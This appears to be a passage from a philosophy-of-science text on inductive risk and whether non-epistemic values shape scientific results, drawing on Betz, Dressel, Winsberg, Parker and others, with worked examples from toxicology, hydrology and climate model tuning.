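Isaac Levi, in papers of 1960 and 1962, defended science against Rudner's argument by separating belief from action. Uygun Tunç and Tunç take up his diagnosis that the argument needs a hidden premise, namely that accepting a hypothesis as true is the same as deciding to act on it. But people can believe a hypothesis without being willing to stake much on it, and they can also act on one they don't believe. Uygun Tunç and Tunç point out that engineers routinely use Newtonian mechanics while knowing that it is strictly false, because the better theory would only make their work harder.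 Policymakers sometimes act on weak evidence because waiting would be worse, and scientists don't start believing the hypothesis as a result.

A scientist who cares only about the truth still has to decide how cautious to be, and Levi thought this could be done without consulting ethics. The scientist starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and rejects it if the data count strongly enough against it. Otherwise the scientist suspends judgement rather than concluding that there is no effect. Since suspending judgement isn't a mistake, the only possible error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and the significance level shows how cautious the scientist is about doing so.

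The physicists who announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 worked roughly this way. They required a signal so strong that known processes alone would produce it only about once in 3.5 million times. They had good technical reasons to be strict. They were searching across many possible masses, which made it more likely that something would look like a particle by chance. Their models of the known processes might have been slightly wrong, and a false discovery would have sent later research in the wrong direction. They may also have feared embarrassment, but the technical reasons were enough on their own, and none of them concerns anyone's health or income.

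A toxicologist could do the same with dioxin by treating "no effect" as the null hypothesis, demanding strong evidence against it, and suspending judgement otherwise. This works as long as every reader understands what suspended judgement means. Suspending judgement helps the manufacturer if the law leaves a chemical on sale until someone shows that it is harmful, but keeps the chemical off the market if the law requires proof of safety first. These consequences bear on what the toxicologist should write in a report for an agency that tends to read "no significant effect" as "safe", though Levi could fairly say that they are the legislature's responsibility and have no bearing on what the toxicologist should believe.

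Uygun Tunç and Tunç add that letting the stakes set the standard of evidence in each study would make studies harder to compare and combine. If one team accepts its hypothesis at the 1 percent level and another accepts a different hypothesis at the 5 percent level, it would be a mistake to treat both as equally established unless there is a scientific reason for the difference. In economics, psychology and political science, researchers use the same 5 percent level whether a hypothesis would please conservatives or feminists, which is some evidence that political values don't determine the level. Particle physicists are far stricter than psychologists, but Uygun Tunç and Tunç attribute this to differences in sample size and in how often a field's hypotheses turn out to be true.

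One of their examples is a drug that might raise women's risk of breast cancer. Researchers who think a missed danger is worse than a false alarm relax the significance level from 5 to 9 percent. They still cannot explain why a result at 8.99 percent should count when one at 9.01 percent should not, and they have made false alarms more common. The first complaint does not show that the stakes should play no part in setting the level. Nobody can justify a speed limit of exactly 30 over 31 either, yet there are good reasons to prefer 30 to 90 outside a school. The case for a shared standard is stronger, and such a standard still lets the stakes matter later. If researchers publish their data, a regulator who worries more about missed dangers can apply a more lenient test to the same data.

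Ernan McMullin proposed a similar division of labour in a 1982 address to the Philosophy of Science Association. He held that practical consequences matter when people apply a theory, so weighing them is the job of whoever applies it and is not part of the scientific work.

Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, thinks Rudner missed this division because he used "scientist" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a scientist investigates nature and reports how the evidence bears on a hypothesis. In the broad sense, a scientist also hires staff, decides whether the laboratory's waste may reach a nearby stream, and recommends procedures to drug manufacturers. Accepting that a procedure yields an uncontaminated drug harms nobody, but publishing the procedure in a manual might. Norton concludes that scientists make ethical judgements as members of society and not as scientists.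 He also thinks cases like Rudner's are rare. Niels Bohr, for example, could hardly have demanded more evidence for his 1913 model of the atom out of concern about nuclear weapons.

Bohr's case refutes the claim that scientists always make an ethical judgement when they accept a hypothesis. It isn't an objection to Douglas, who exempts research with no foreseeable effect on outsiders. The narrow sense of "scientist" is also hard to isolate in toxicology, because regulators rely on such studies to set limits and the people counting the tumours know this.

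Uygun Tunç and Tunç distinguish between speech and conduct. They count publishing a result as speech, so researchers owe their readers honesty about their methods and must not claim more than those methods support. Setting a limit on a chemical is conduct, and the officials who do it owe the public an assessment of the likely harms and benefits. When scientists publish, they usually write that their results "suggest" something, which is weaker than assuring readers that it is true.

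The distinction is useful, but speakers can be careless too. A pharmacist who tells a customer how many tablets to take has only spoken, but is still responsible for checking the dose. Douglas's argument from negligence can apply to advice in the same way. Scientists can meet much of that responsibility by reporting their uncertainty honestly, so much of the defence of the value-free ideal depends on how well they can do this.

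### Hedging until nobody doubts the claim

Scientists often have no trustworthy probability to report. Betz thinks both sides of the debate have given probabilities too much attention, because scientists can express uncertainty in many other ways. They can give a range, say that something is possible, or say that they have not been able to rule it out. They can also say that a result holds if you accept a certain error rate. Each of these hedged claims is weaker than an unhedged one and needs less evidence.

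Scientists can therefore keep weakening a claim until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt. Betz takes as his benchmark the many statements that decision-makers already treat as plain facts, such as that plutonium is toxic or that coal burns. These could in principle be wrong, but nobody sets policy with that in mind. He argues that if a hedged claim is equally secure, policymakers can rely on it in the same way, and the scientist takes no risk of error that requires a moral judgement.

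He finds a working example in the guidance that the IPCC gives to the authors of its reports. It distinguishes six states of knowledge, and the appropriate form of report depends on which one applies:

- The authors know little about the process, or nobody can measure it.
- They know whether a quantity will rise or fall, but have little idea by how much.
- They can give an order of magnitude.
- They can give a range.
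- They can give a probability for an event or a range of outcomes.
- They can give a full probability distribution.

As Betz reads the guidance, authors who can't agree on one kind of statement should make a weaker one, so a group that disagrees about a range should offer only an order of magnitude. If they can't agree on any weaker estimate, they report that they do not know. This is his answer to Douglas's objection that an estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain. He agrees that some estimates are uncertain but argues that a complete admission of ignorance is not. He imagines a "frank scientist" who tells a government which consequences of one policy are possible and which consequences of another she can exclude, and then says that choosing how much risk to take is the government's job.

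We can try this with data from the dioxin study by asking how many more rats in every hundred had liver tumours at the middle dose than in the control group.

| What the scientist reports | Extra rats with tumours per 100 |
|---|---|
| The 1990 reading alone | 16 |
| The lowest and highest of the three readings | 16 to 35 |
| The same, allowing for chance at the 95 percent level | 5 to 51 |
| The same, allowing for chance at the 99.9 percent level | −3 to 62 |

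The last two rows use a standard approximation. If a fraction *d* of the 50 dosed rats and a fraction *c* of the 86 control rats had tumours, the interval for each reading is

*d* − *c* ± *z* √( *d*(1 − *d*)/50 + *c*(1 − *c*)/86 )

where *z* is 1.96 for the 95 percent level and 3.29 for the 99.9 percent level. Each row then runs from the lowest end of any reading's interval to the highest.

A wider range is harder to dispute but less useful. The paper industry and an environmental group could probably both accept the last row, but its range includes zero, so a scientist who reports only that row no longer claims that the middle dose promotes tumours, even though all three readings showed a significant increase at that dose. A regulator also can't tell from the row that figures in the middle of the range fit the counts much better than figures at the ends.

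On Betz's approach, the scientist could report each reading separately and say who made it, instead of giving a single wide range. For the lowest dose, the scientist could add that there would be no extra tumours if the chemical has a threshold above that dose, and between 1.6 and 3.5 extra per hundred rats if the risk is proportional to the dose. This kind of hedging works well because each statement is easy to defend and the regulator can see from them what the disagreement is about. Betz observes that Douglas recommends something similar, which suggests that they disagree less about practice than about what to call it.

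The difficulty is the number of statements. Three readings, two models of dose and three significance levels already give 18 combinations. Ten further choices with two options each would multiply that by 1,024, to 18,432. No official will read them all, so somebody has to decide which ones go in the summary. Betz grants that scientists may lack the means to identify every uncertainty and run every check, but he treats this as a practical obstacle and still considers the value-free ideal something to aim for.

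How far to hedge is also a choice, and it depends on how much a scientist values telling people true and useful things compared with avoiding saying anything false. Betz's benchmark sets the same balance for every topic, which protects it from manipulation, but it gives far more weight to avoiding false claims than to providing informative ones. Betz could reply that hedging loses no information, because a scientist can list whatever remains possible. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the people who receive the list can use it.

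There is some reason to think that caution of this kind accumulates. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, looked at how often the IPCC attaches its terms for confidence and likelihood to climate findings. They regard the evidence that humans are changing the climate as settled, and argue that this vocabulary supports conservative assessments. If governments read guarded wording as a reason to wait, the delay harms people. Betz takes this sort of worry seriously but treats it as a separate objection, and complains that philosophers who raise it offer little detailed evidence. His complaint seems fair, since whether hedged advice leads to worse decisions is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies between agencies.

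Hedging also offers a response to the "replication crisis" in psychology and medicine, in which many published findings failed to reappear when other researchers repeated the studies. Sikorski (2024) argues in *Values, bias and replicability* that philosophers who let non-epistemic values into the justification of hypotheses end up having to legitimize some of the practices behind the crisis, such as biased choices of method. Two teams with different values may choose different methods and get inconsistent results. If both hedge, following Betz, they can avoid the choices on which they disagree. Douglas would answer that she also condemns choosing a method to get a desired result. But the paper industry's tumour count showed how hard it is to tell deliberate bias from honest caution, a distinction that hedged results would make unnecessary.

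Betz has a good answer to the claim that scientists *cannot* avoid value judgements, at least when they have time to explore the alternatives and their readers are patient enough to study them. He has less to say against the view that they *should* sometimes give a plainer and riskier answer because the public needs one.

### What a perfect scientist could ignore

Hurried officials and careless readers are problems of practice, and the ideal only has to be achievable in principle. Dressel therefore asks whether inductive risk would trouble a perfect scientist, one who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias, and puts the advancement of science ahead of other aims. The scientist has to decide, say, whether to use a certain model in a study. The choice may benefit science, for instance by opening up new research, and it may benefit society. A number *T* between 0 and 1 sets the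 balance:

total value = *T* × scientific value + (1 − *T*) × social value

Each value here is already an expected value, so it accounts for the probability of each outcome. A scientist who follows the value-free ideal sets *T* to 1 and ignores everything outside science. The mathematics allows this, so Dressel concludes that inductive risk does not force values on the perfect scientist.

A critic could object that setting *T* to 1 is itself a moral judgement that consequences for society don't matter. Dressel answers that ignoring a harm is different from approving of it. A funding agency is allowed to disregard what a rejection will do to an applicant's career, but not to set out to damage that career. He adds that the judgement behind *T* = 1 is just the value-free ideal itself, so setting *T* to 1 adds no new judgement. This reply is logically sound, but a critic who rejects the ideal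 on moral grounds will reject *T* = 1 on the same grounds.

Dressel thinks the critics are partly right on the moral question of whether the perfect scientist should ever set *T* below 1. Suppose two models are each worth 10 to science, but the first is worth 3 to society and the second is worth 8. With *T* at 1 they tie, and the scientist could choose either. With *T* at 0.9 the totals are 9.3 and 9.8. Choosing the second model does some good without any loss to science, so Dressel considers it both irrational and blameworthy not to choose it.

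Suppose the second model is worth only 9 to science. With *T* at 1, the first model scores 10 and the second 9. With *T* at 0.8, the second scores higher, 8.8 to 8.6, and a scientist who chooses it gives up some scientific value for a social benefit. Dressel thinks a perfect scientist would not do this, but that real scientists sometimes may, if the social benefit is much larger than the scientific loss and they present the choice openly as an ethical one.

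He argues that near-ties are common enough to matter, even if exact ties are rare. In a young field, nobody knows which approach will succeed. Probabilities are also seldom precise, and a scientist who can only place a probability between 0.3 and 0.4 often cannot rank two options. But two hypotheses with equal evidence are not necessarily tied, because one may be more useful for later research.

Dressel's verdict depends on his definition of the perfect scientist as someone who puts science first, and who therefore won't trade it for anything else. Readers who think a good scientist also has duties to the public can accept all his calculations and still want a lower *T*. He does establish that the inductive risk argument needs a moral premise about those duties, which uncertainty alone doesn't supply.

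A follower of Betz could try to avoid even the ties by using both models and reporting both results. This is often possible with computer models, but it wasn't for the two-year dioxin study. Its designers had to decide how many animals to use and how far apart to space the doses, and those choices determined which effects the study could detect. Scientists can describe such choices afterwards and warn about effects the study may have missed, but they can't report the results a different design would have produced.

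## The argument that values shape the models themselves

Scientists can sometimes undo the effect of a value-laden choice. Suppose a toxicologist has two stains for finding diseased tissue in rats. The sensitive stain marks 95 percent of diseased rats but also 20 percent of healthy ones. The strict stain marks 75 percent of diseased rats and 2 percent of healthy ones. The toxicologist may pick the sensitive stain to avoid missing a hazard, or the strict one to avoid false alarms. If 300 rats in 1,000 are diseased, the sensitive stain will mark about 425 and the strict one about 239.

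Anyone who knows these error rates can work back to the number of diseased rats. They subtract the marks they would expect if every rat were healthy, then divide by how much more often the stain marks a diseased rat than a healthy one:

- Sensitive stain: (425 − 0.20 × 1,000) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 300
- Strict stain: (239 − 0.02 × 1,000) / (0.75 − 0.02) = 300

Both stains lead to the same estimate, so the toxicologist's fears no longer affect it. More generally, a follower of Jeffrey can reply to Douglas that scientists may use any method they like, provided they allow for its errors when they report a probability.

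Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg argued that this answer fails for climate models, and Winsberg argued it again in a 2012 paper. A climate model contains thousands of choices like the choice of stain, and nobody knows the error rates.

### How priorities become part of a model

Modellers describe the climate with equations and have a computer solve them in small steps of time. They cannot include everything they know. The philosopher Wendy Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, points out that the computer has to finish before the climate actually changes. Individual clouds, for example, are too small for the model's coarse grid, so modellers replace them with simplified formulas, and it is rarely clear which formula is best. Winsberg calls a choice like this unforced, because neither theory nor evidence shows that one option is better than all the others.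 His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Modellers want some predictions to be accurate more than others, often for social reasons. People care about surface temperature and drought, and few care about the height at which air pressure falls to 200 millibars.
2. These priorities influence which process modellers add next, how much detail they give it, and which errors they tolerate. The model tends to be most accurate where they have worked hardest.
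3. Early choices constrain later ones, so old priorities continue to affect the model after people have stopped caring about them.
4. Scientists estimate probabilities from the results of these models, so different priorities would have led to different probabilities.
5. Nobody can now work out what difference each past choice made, so nobody can correct for it.

Early choices persist partly because modellers rely on errors that cancel. Suppose a group adds sea ice to its model with a formula that makes the Arctic 2 degrees too cold. Later it adds ocean currents, with a formula that makes the Arctic 2 degrees too warm. The temperatures now come out right. Ten years later, someone finds a perfect formula for the ice, but using it would make the model's Arctic 2 degrees too warm. Unless the group reworks the ocean as well, it will probably keep the old ice formula. A group that had started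 with the ocean would have had to compensate for different errors, and would have ended up with a different model.

The simplest way to get a probability from climate models is to run many of them and count how many project a given outcome. If 30 out of 40 models project more than 2 degrees of warming, the estimate is 75 percent. If the modellers had cared more about rainfall, a few of those models might have given results on the other side of 2 degrees.

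Averaging the results of 40 climate models may not cancel out their errors, because the models share code and techniques, and no modelling group wants its model to be the odd one out. Winsberg compares this to measuring a barn by averaging the answers of many carpenters who use the same tape measure. More carpenters won't help if the tape is faulty or if they all learned the same bad technique, and some may adjust their figures to avoid standing out.

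To correct the results, the toxicologist had to know four error rates. One American climate model of the mid-2000s had over a million lines of code, over a thousand parameter options, and components written by more than 100 people. Correcting its results in the same way would require knowing how every choice in the model shifted the prediction, including choices that only make sense given earlier ones.

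Winsberg thinks values can also enter climate models as Douglas described, when a modeller chooses an option because it makes one kind of error less likely. The argument from priorities is newer, and it applies even if nobody involved has a view on whether false alarms are worse than missed dangers.

### A model in place of background knowledge

Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, restate the argument for Bayesians, who update the probability of a hypothesis by Bayes' rule:

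p(*H* | *e* & *B*) = p(*H* | *B*) × p(*e* | *H* & *B*) / p(*e* | *B*)

Here *H* is the hypothesis, *e* is the new evidence, and *B* is everything the scientist already knew. The prior is the probability of *H* before the evidence, and the posterior, on the left side of the formula, is the probability afterwards. Nothing in the formula refers to values, but values influence what people investigate and therefore what is in *B*.

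Scientists cannot calculate with everything they know about the atmosphere, so they replace *B* with *B*′, which contains a model that leaves out some of that knowledge and distorts some of the rest. They then calculate p(*H* | *e* & *B*′). Different priorities would have led to different distortions, and usually to a different probability, even with the same knowledge and evidence.

One of Parker and Winsberg's examples is a set of British climate projections published in 2009. The scientists listed uncertain parameters in a climate model and gave each a range of plausible values. They ran the model with many combinations, gave more weight to the combinations that best matched past data, and used those weights to assign probabilities to future changes. They also allowed for remaining error, which they estimated partly from how much models from other centres disagreed. This is about as careful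 as a Bayesian calculation gets in practice, but it still depends throughout on models that people built with particular priorities.

For a smaller example, imagine two groups of hydrologists who model the same river and know the same facts about it. One group works for the flood-warning service and models in detail how soil absorbs rain until the soil is saturated. The other advises farmers on summer water shortages and assumes that soil absorbs water at a constant rate, which makes little difference in a dry month. One winter evening, a gauge upstream shows the river rising fast. Both groups start from the town's records, which put the chance of a flood after this kind of storm at 0.10. Each group then simulates many storms with its model and checks how often the gauge rises like this when a flood follows and when it doesn't.

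| | Flood-warning model | Water-shortage model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood before the reading | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the reading if a flood follows | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the reading if no flood follows | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a flood given the reading | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule:

- Flood-warning model: (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40
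- Water-shortage model: (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.22 = 0.18

If the town thinks a missed flood is three times as bad as a false alarm, it should act whenever the probability of a flood is above 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. So it would close the riverside road given the first figure and leave it open given the second. Neither group of hydrologists weighed missed floods against false alarms. Their figures differ because the farmers' advisers cared about a different season.

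Using the flood-warning model for floods solves the problem in this case, but Parker and Winsberg reply that scientists usually don't have a separate model for every purpose, because a large one takes a team many years to build. Someone who wants to know whether the river will be too warm for salmon may have to use one of these two models, although neither group considered salmon when building theirs.

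If the two models differ only in one soil formula, the hydrologists could also try the toxicologist's remedy by working out the formula's effect and correcting for it. They could not do this for hundreds of simplifications that affect one another, some made by people who left long ago.

Bayesian convergence theorems show that people with different priors will come to agree as evidence accumulates, provided that nobody has ruled anything out in advance and everyone agrees on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. The two river models assign different probabilities to the same evidence, so the theorems don't guarantee that more of it will bring their figures together. If a second gauge independently provides equally strong evidence, the probabilities become 0.80 and 0.31, which are further apart than before. Enough readings of this kind would eventually push both figures close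 to 1, but the road would flood before then.

Parker and Winsberg do not think this influence amounts to wishful thinking. Giving priority to rainfall in Germany does not lead a German weather service to make rain in Hamburg seem more or less likely. But the influence can still be unfair. If North American and European services produce the only global forecasts that some African countries can get, and none of those services gives priority to rainfall there, people in those countries may get worse warnings of floods and droughts. Similarly, an ecosystem model might lump together several species that play similar roles in the food web, even though a community unknown to the modellers depends on one of them for food. That community couldn't use the model to find out how a new policy would affect its food supply.

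### The risk of choosing the wrong representation

The harm in the food-web case could have happened without anyone saying anything false. Harvard and Winsberg (2022), in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, think such harms should have their own name. They use "inductive risk" only for the risk of endorsing a false claim about the world, and "representational risk" for the risk of representing something in a way that is inadequate for somebody's purpose.

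To keep the two apart, they borrow the terms hazard, hazardous event and harm from safety engineering. For a motorcyclist, these are riding, crashing and getting hurt.

| | Inductive risk | Representational risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | Endorsing a claim | Choosing how to represent something |
| **Hazardous event** | The claim is false | The choice is inadequate for someone's purpose |
| **Harm** | Whatever bad consequences follow | Whatever bad consequences follow |

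Idealizations fit the right-hand column much better than the left. Modellers usually know that an idealization is false, so they are not taking a chance on its being true. A climate modeller who leaves out the centrifugal effect of the Earth's rotation, for example, may compensate by making gravity vary between the equator and the poles. The adjusted figures are false, but they work better in the model than the true ones would. Other parameters have no true value. A model may need a single speed at which ice crystals fall through clouds, although real crystals fall at many different speeds. The modeller can ask whether the chosen speed is good enough for the model's intended use, but not how much evidence would justify accepting it as true.

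A representation can be accurate and still not give people the information they need. For example, a company might run a clinical trial comparing its new drug with a placebo and correctly report that the drug works better. But patients and doctors usually want to know whether it works better than the drug they already use, which the trial did not test.

Harvard and Winsberg conclude that values have a direct role in choosing representations, because the choice depends on what people want the representation for. They suggest that Douglas's rule might survive in a narrower form, where the restriction of values to an indirect role applies only when scientists decide whether to endorse a claim.

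How serious a problem this is for the value-free ideal depends on what "adequate" means. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, defines a model as adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if using it that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. Adequacy therefore depends on both the model's accuracy and how well it suits its users, their methods and the circumstances. For example, a model with highly accurate equations can be inadequate for explaining something if the equations are too complex for its users to see the explanation in them.

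This definition gives defenders of the ideal a good reply. They can say that choosing a model's purpose is like choosing a research question, which the ideal has always allowed. One of Parker's examples is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes along a coast. Forecasters want to predict whether the water will pass a hazardous level at particular places within 48 hours. People want to know this because of their values, but whether forecasters who use the model usually get it right is a question of fact.

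This is hard to accept because people constantly reuse models for new purposes, and a new purpose can turn a harmless idealization into a serious error. A climate model that represents the ocean as a slab with no internal motion is clearly unsuitable for studying how ocean currents will change. A mismatch caused by the water-shortage model's treatment of soil would be harder to notice.

Inductive risk arises again when someone claims that a model is adequate for a purpose, such as predicting storm surge, because that claim could be false. Parker allows that how reliable a model must be can depend on how important its purpose is, and she recommends more careful checks when wrongly trusting it would do serious harm. So someone who puts all the idealizations in Harvard and Winsberg's right-hand column still has to decide how much evidence of adequacy is enough.

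### Causing a choice, justifying it and changing the result

Parker raises two objections to Winsberg's original argument. Both suggest that he exaggerates how much influence values have, though Parker does not intend either to refute the argument.

Parker first objects to Winsberg's claim that "no unforced methodological choice can be made in a value vacuum". She argues that something other than social values may settle such a choice. A group deciding which process to add next might pick one because it already has the code, because its members are experts on it, or because a leading group has included it and everyone now expects it. Winsberg could reply that values must have produced the shortlist, to which Parker answers that scientific reasons might have done so, since clouds and precipitation, for instance, affect many other parts of the climate even over short periods. Majszak (2025)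 says that tacit knowledge and intuition also settle uncertain choices in climate science, and considers them just as subjective as value judgements.

The objection is easier to assess if we separate three claims that people often run together:

- **Values caused a choice.** This is a claim about history, and the evidence for it would be records, interviews or a pattern of choices that nothing else explains.
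- **Justifying the choice requires values.** This is a claim about reasons, and it can be true even if the person who made the choice never thought about values.
- **Values changed the result.** This requires both that values made a difference to some choice and that the choice made a difference to what came out.

The stain example satisfies the first two claims but not the third, because the toxicologist corrected for the choice. A process that modellers added because they had the code for it may have changed the model's predictions a great deal, even if no social value caused the choice. So showing that a prediction is sensitive to a modelling decision does not show that values influenced the prediction.

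Parker's examples are therefore a strong objection to the claim about causes. Winsberg offered no survey of actual decisions, and he accepts that the motives behind most of them are now hidden. In later work he says that he is not making historical or psychological claims. He means that any defence of these choices would have to say which predictions and which errors matter most. Examples of choices made for convenience are much less effective against this claim. A group can explain that it added a process because it already had the code. But if another country badly needed a different process, the group could defend its choice only by arguing that the time it saved was worth more than the help it could have given. However, the claim Winsberg falls back on is about justification, so it does not establish that values have changed any climate prediction.

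Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, gives examples in which the causes and the reasons are completely separate. A physicist orders a Geiger counter from a catalogue without knowing what trade-offs went into its design. A hospital technician prepares blood results with standard devices and chemicals, and may do it very well without understanding how often each of them produces errors, or in which direction. It would be strange to say that the results express the technician's values.

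Yet each procedure strikes some balance between the two kinds of error, just as the 5 percent significance level does when researchers use it out of habit. Magnus concludes that the values involved may belong to an institution, or to the people who set up the convention or built the instrument. The philosopher Per Wikman-Svahn calls this persistence of old values "value inertia". Nobody can avoid it entirely, since a laboratory that constantly reconsidered all its instruments would get no work done. But institutions should be able to reopen old choices when circumstances change.

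The values that shape a model may not be anyone's. Magnus imagines an engineer who cuts corners to release software on time, leaving its users with risks that neither they nor the company would have chosen. Harvard and Winsberg quote a case from an interview study of health economists, who use models to compare the costs and benefits of treatments. One economist recalled of a model and its assumptions that "me and another guy made it up in a week" because they had a deadline. The economist still sees the same assumptions used in a distant country, and doesn't know whether they are right. It would be a mistake to search them for a hidden moral view, but they still affect which treatments look worth paying for, and someone who had to defend them today would need to say which patients and which errors matter most.

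### Coarser estimates and the older argument

Parker's second objection concerns how much values can change the result. Winsberg's argument is about precise probabilities, which change whenever the models change. Parker argues that scientists don't understand the climate well enough to say that a probability is 0.38 rather than 0.37 or 0.39, so they shouldn't report such figures. Reporting a broad category is more honest, and the result is less sensitive to modelling choices.

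The IPCC already reports uncertainty in broad categories such as "likely". In one scenario with fairly high emissions, every model projection showed warming of more than 2 degrees by 2100, and the experts called that outcome "likely". Parker and Winsberg think the experts would probably have said the same if only 96 percent of the projections had shown it. If so, slightly different priorities in past modelling would not have changed what governments read.

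The river example shows a drawback of broad categories. On the IPCC's scale, 0.18 is "unlikely" and 0.40 is "about as likely as not", so the two models would still lead to different reports. If the second figure were 0.30, both would count as "unlikely" and the difference would disappear from the report. But 0.18 and 0.30 fall on opposite sides of the town's threshold of 0.25, so the category would remove the influence of the modellers' priorities by removing information the town needs.

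Parker and Winsberg also doubt that experts can choose a category independently of their models. Scientists use models because the systems they study are too complex to reason about unaided, and their sense of what is plausible comes partly from watching what the models do.

Winsberg agrees that broad ranges are the best way to report climate predictions, but he denies that they are free of values. In 2007, the IPCC gave "likely" ranges for warming that ran from 40 percent below the average of the models to 60 percent above it. How far to hedge was again a choice, and Winsberg thinks it reflects a judgement about whether saying too little or being wrong would be worse. "Likely" openly leaves up to a one-in-three chance that warming falls outside the range, which weakens his objection somewhat. But the experts couldn't be certain that the chance was no more than one in three, so they still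 had to decide that they were sure enough to publish.

This is the older argument of Rudner and Douglas, applied to uncertainty about an estimate of uncertainty. Parker considers it almost tailor-made for climate science, and giving broad ranges does not avoid it. She describes a similar debate already under way among climate researchers. Some object to publishing precise probabilities mainly because current knowledge does not support them, but also because officials who take the figures at face value may plan badly and people may get hurt.

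In their report on the British projections, the scientists advised users to rely on the probabilities between the 10 and 90 percent levels but not on the more extreme ones, although they admitted elsewhere that they had left out some significant sources of uncertainty. Parker thinks experts in this position offer estimates they don't fully endorse.

She does not endorse the older argument, because scientists who have done their best to describe their uncertainty may have no further duty to consider what happens if the description is wrong. Winsberg doubts the argument for a different reason. He thinks it doesn't answer Jeffrey, who holds that people simply have degrees of belief and need not accept any further claim about them. Winsberg designed the argument from priorities to work even if Jeffrey is right about this.

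*Making Uncertainties Explicit* proposes two conditions under which scientists could live up to Jeffrey's ideal. Their choices of method must add very little uncertainty about the uncertainty they report, and both scientists and decision-makers must be unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand those reports. A toxicologist with two well-tested stains and a competent regulator might meet both conditions, but the chapter concludes that climate science does not.

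## How much values change results in climate modelling

Climate scientists have described some of their choices in enough detail to check, case by case, whether values caused a choice, whether justifying it requires values, and whether it changed the result. None of these cases casts doubt on the finding that greenhouse gases are warming the planet. Even the least sensitive models project substantial warming, and the evidence also includes basic physics, temperature records and past climates. The choices can affect how much warming scientists expect, how soon they expect it, and what local effects they predict.

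### How a climate model works

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes, typically 25 to 300 kilometres wide, each with its own temperature, wind and humidity. Energy enters the model as sunlight and leaves as reflected light and infrared radiation. To study warming, modellers add carbon dioxide, which traps some of the outgoing infrared, and see what temperature the model settles at.

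Parameterizations are simplified formulas that stand in for clouds and other small-scale processes. One common version treats all the rising air in a grid box as a single average plume. The plume mixes with the drier air around it as it rises, and the modeller has to choose the mixing rate. Nobody can measure this rate directly, because the average plume is a simplification of the many clouds in a real patch of sky.

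These numbers matter because small changes in cloud have large effects. Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre. Clouds cool it by about 20 watts per square metre overall, though scientists know this figure only to within several watts. According to *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, a change of 1 watt per square metre typically shifts a model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees Celsius. A model built from best guesses could therefore settle well above or below the real temperature, so modellers tune it to prevent this.

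### What modellers tune for

The same paper reports a 2014 survey of 23 modelling centres, of which 22 said they adjusted parameters to get properties they wanted. The most common decisive target, for 70 percent of centres, was the balance between the energy entering and leaving at the top of the atmosphere. They adjusted cloud parameters most often. These are scientific priorities, since a model that gains or loses too much energy will drift away from the real climate, whatever its intended use.

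Other targets vary with the centre's interests. Groups that focus on Europe may care more about how much heat the North Atlantic carries, and others more about tropical rain. Improving one feature often makes another worse, so these interests can affect the finished model. This is good evidence for Winsberg's premise that priorities influence modelling choices, and some of those priorities are probably social. But the survey did not measure how much a European focus changes any particular prediction.

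The most disputed tuning target is the warming since industrialization began. In the survey, 35 percent of centres rated it very important or decisive, while 30 percent would not consider it at all. A smaller survey of six American centres, led by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, also found modellers who kept it out of their tuning. Modellers who leave it out want to save the temperature record as an independent test of the model, while those who use it don't want to leave good evidence unused. The two sides disagree about how to learn from evidence, and neither has to appeal to anyone's welfare to make its case.

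A good match to past warming still leaves the future open. A rough formula for the warming so far is

warming ≈ *F* / (*k* + *f*)

where *F* is the extra energy that human activity has added, in watts per square metre, *k* is how much heat the deep ocean takes up for each degree of warming, and *f* is how much more energy Earth loses to space for each degree. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. Doubling adds about 4 watts, so the sensitivity is roughly 4/*f*. Aerosols, which are fine particles mostly from burning fuel, offset part of the greenhouse warming by an uncertain amount. Suppose two models both have a *k* of 0.7.

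| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy added by greenhouse gases | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Energy removed by aerosols | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Net energy added, *F* | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Extra energy lost to space per degree, *f* | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Warming so far | 0.8 degrees | 0.8 degrees |
| Climate sensitivity | 3.1 degrees | 5.0 degrees |

The models give the same results for the past, but Model B projects much more warming as countries clean up their air and greenhouse gases keep accumulating. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found that among real models, too, the more sensitive ones tended to have a smaller *F*. Some groups may have tuned their models to match the temperature record, deliberately or not, although the pattern was less clear in the next generation of models.

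Modellers can also improve a model's match with one set of observations at the expense of another. The American model GFDL-CM3 warmed too little over the twentieth century because its aerosols cooled it too strongly. After finishing it, the modellers found that they could get more realistic warming by making cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size, but the required size was smaller than observations support.

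For a long time, modelling groups published little about how they tuned their models. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* suggests that many modellers regarded tuning as tinkering rather than science, and that some may have worried about helping people who want to discredit climate projections. If they did, this political concern affected what modellers disclosed about their models rather than the models themselves.

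### A model that went from 7 degrees to 2.8

The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg had a model with a climate sensitivity of 3.5 degrees. After using it for a major round of simulations, the institute's modellers found several programming errors, some in the treatment of partly cloudy grid boxes. When they corrected the errors, the sensitivity doubled to about 7 degrees. In the corrected model, low clouds over the tropical oceans vanished quickly as the water warmed, letting more sunlight reach the sea.

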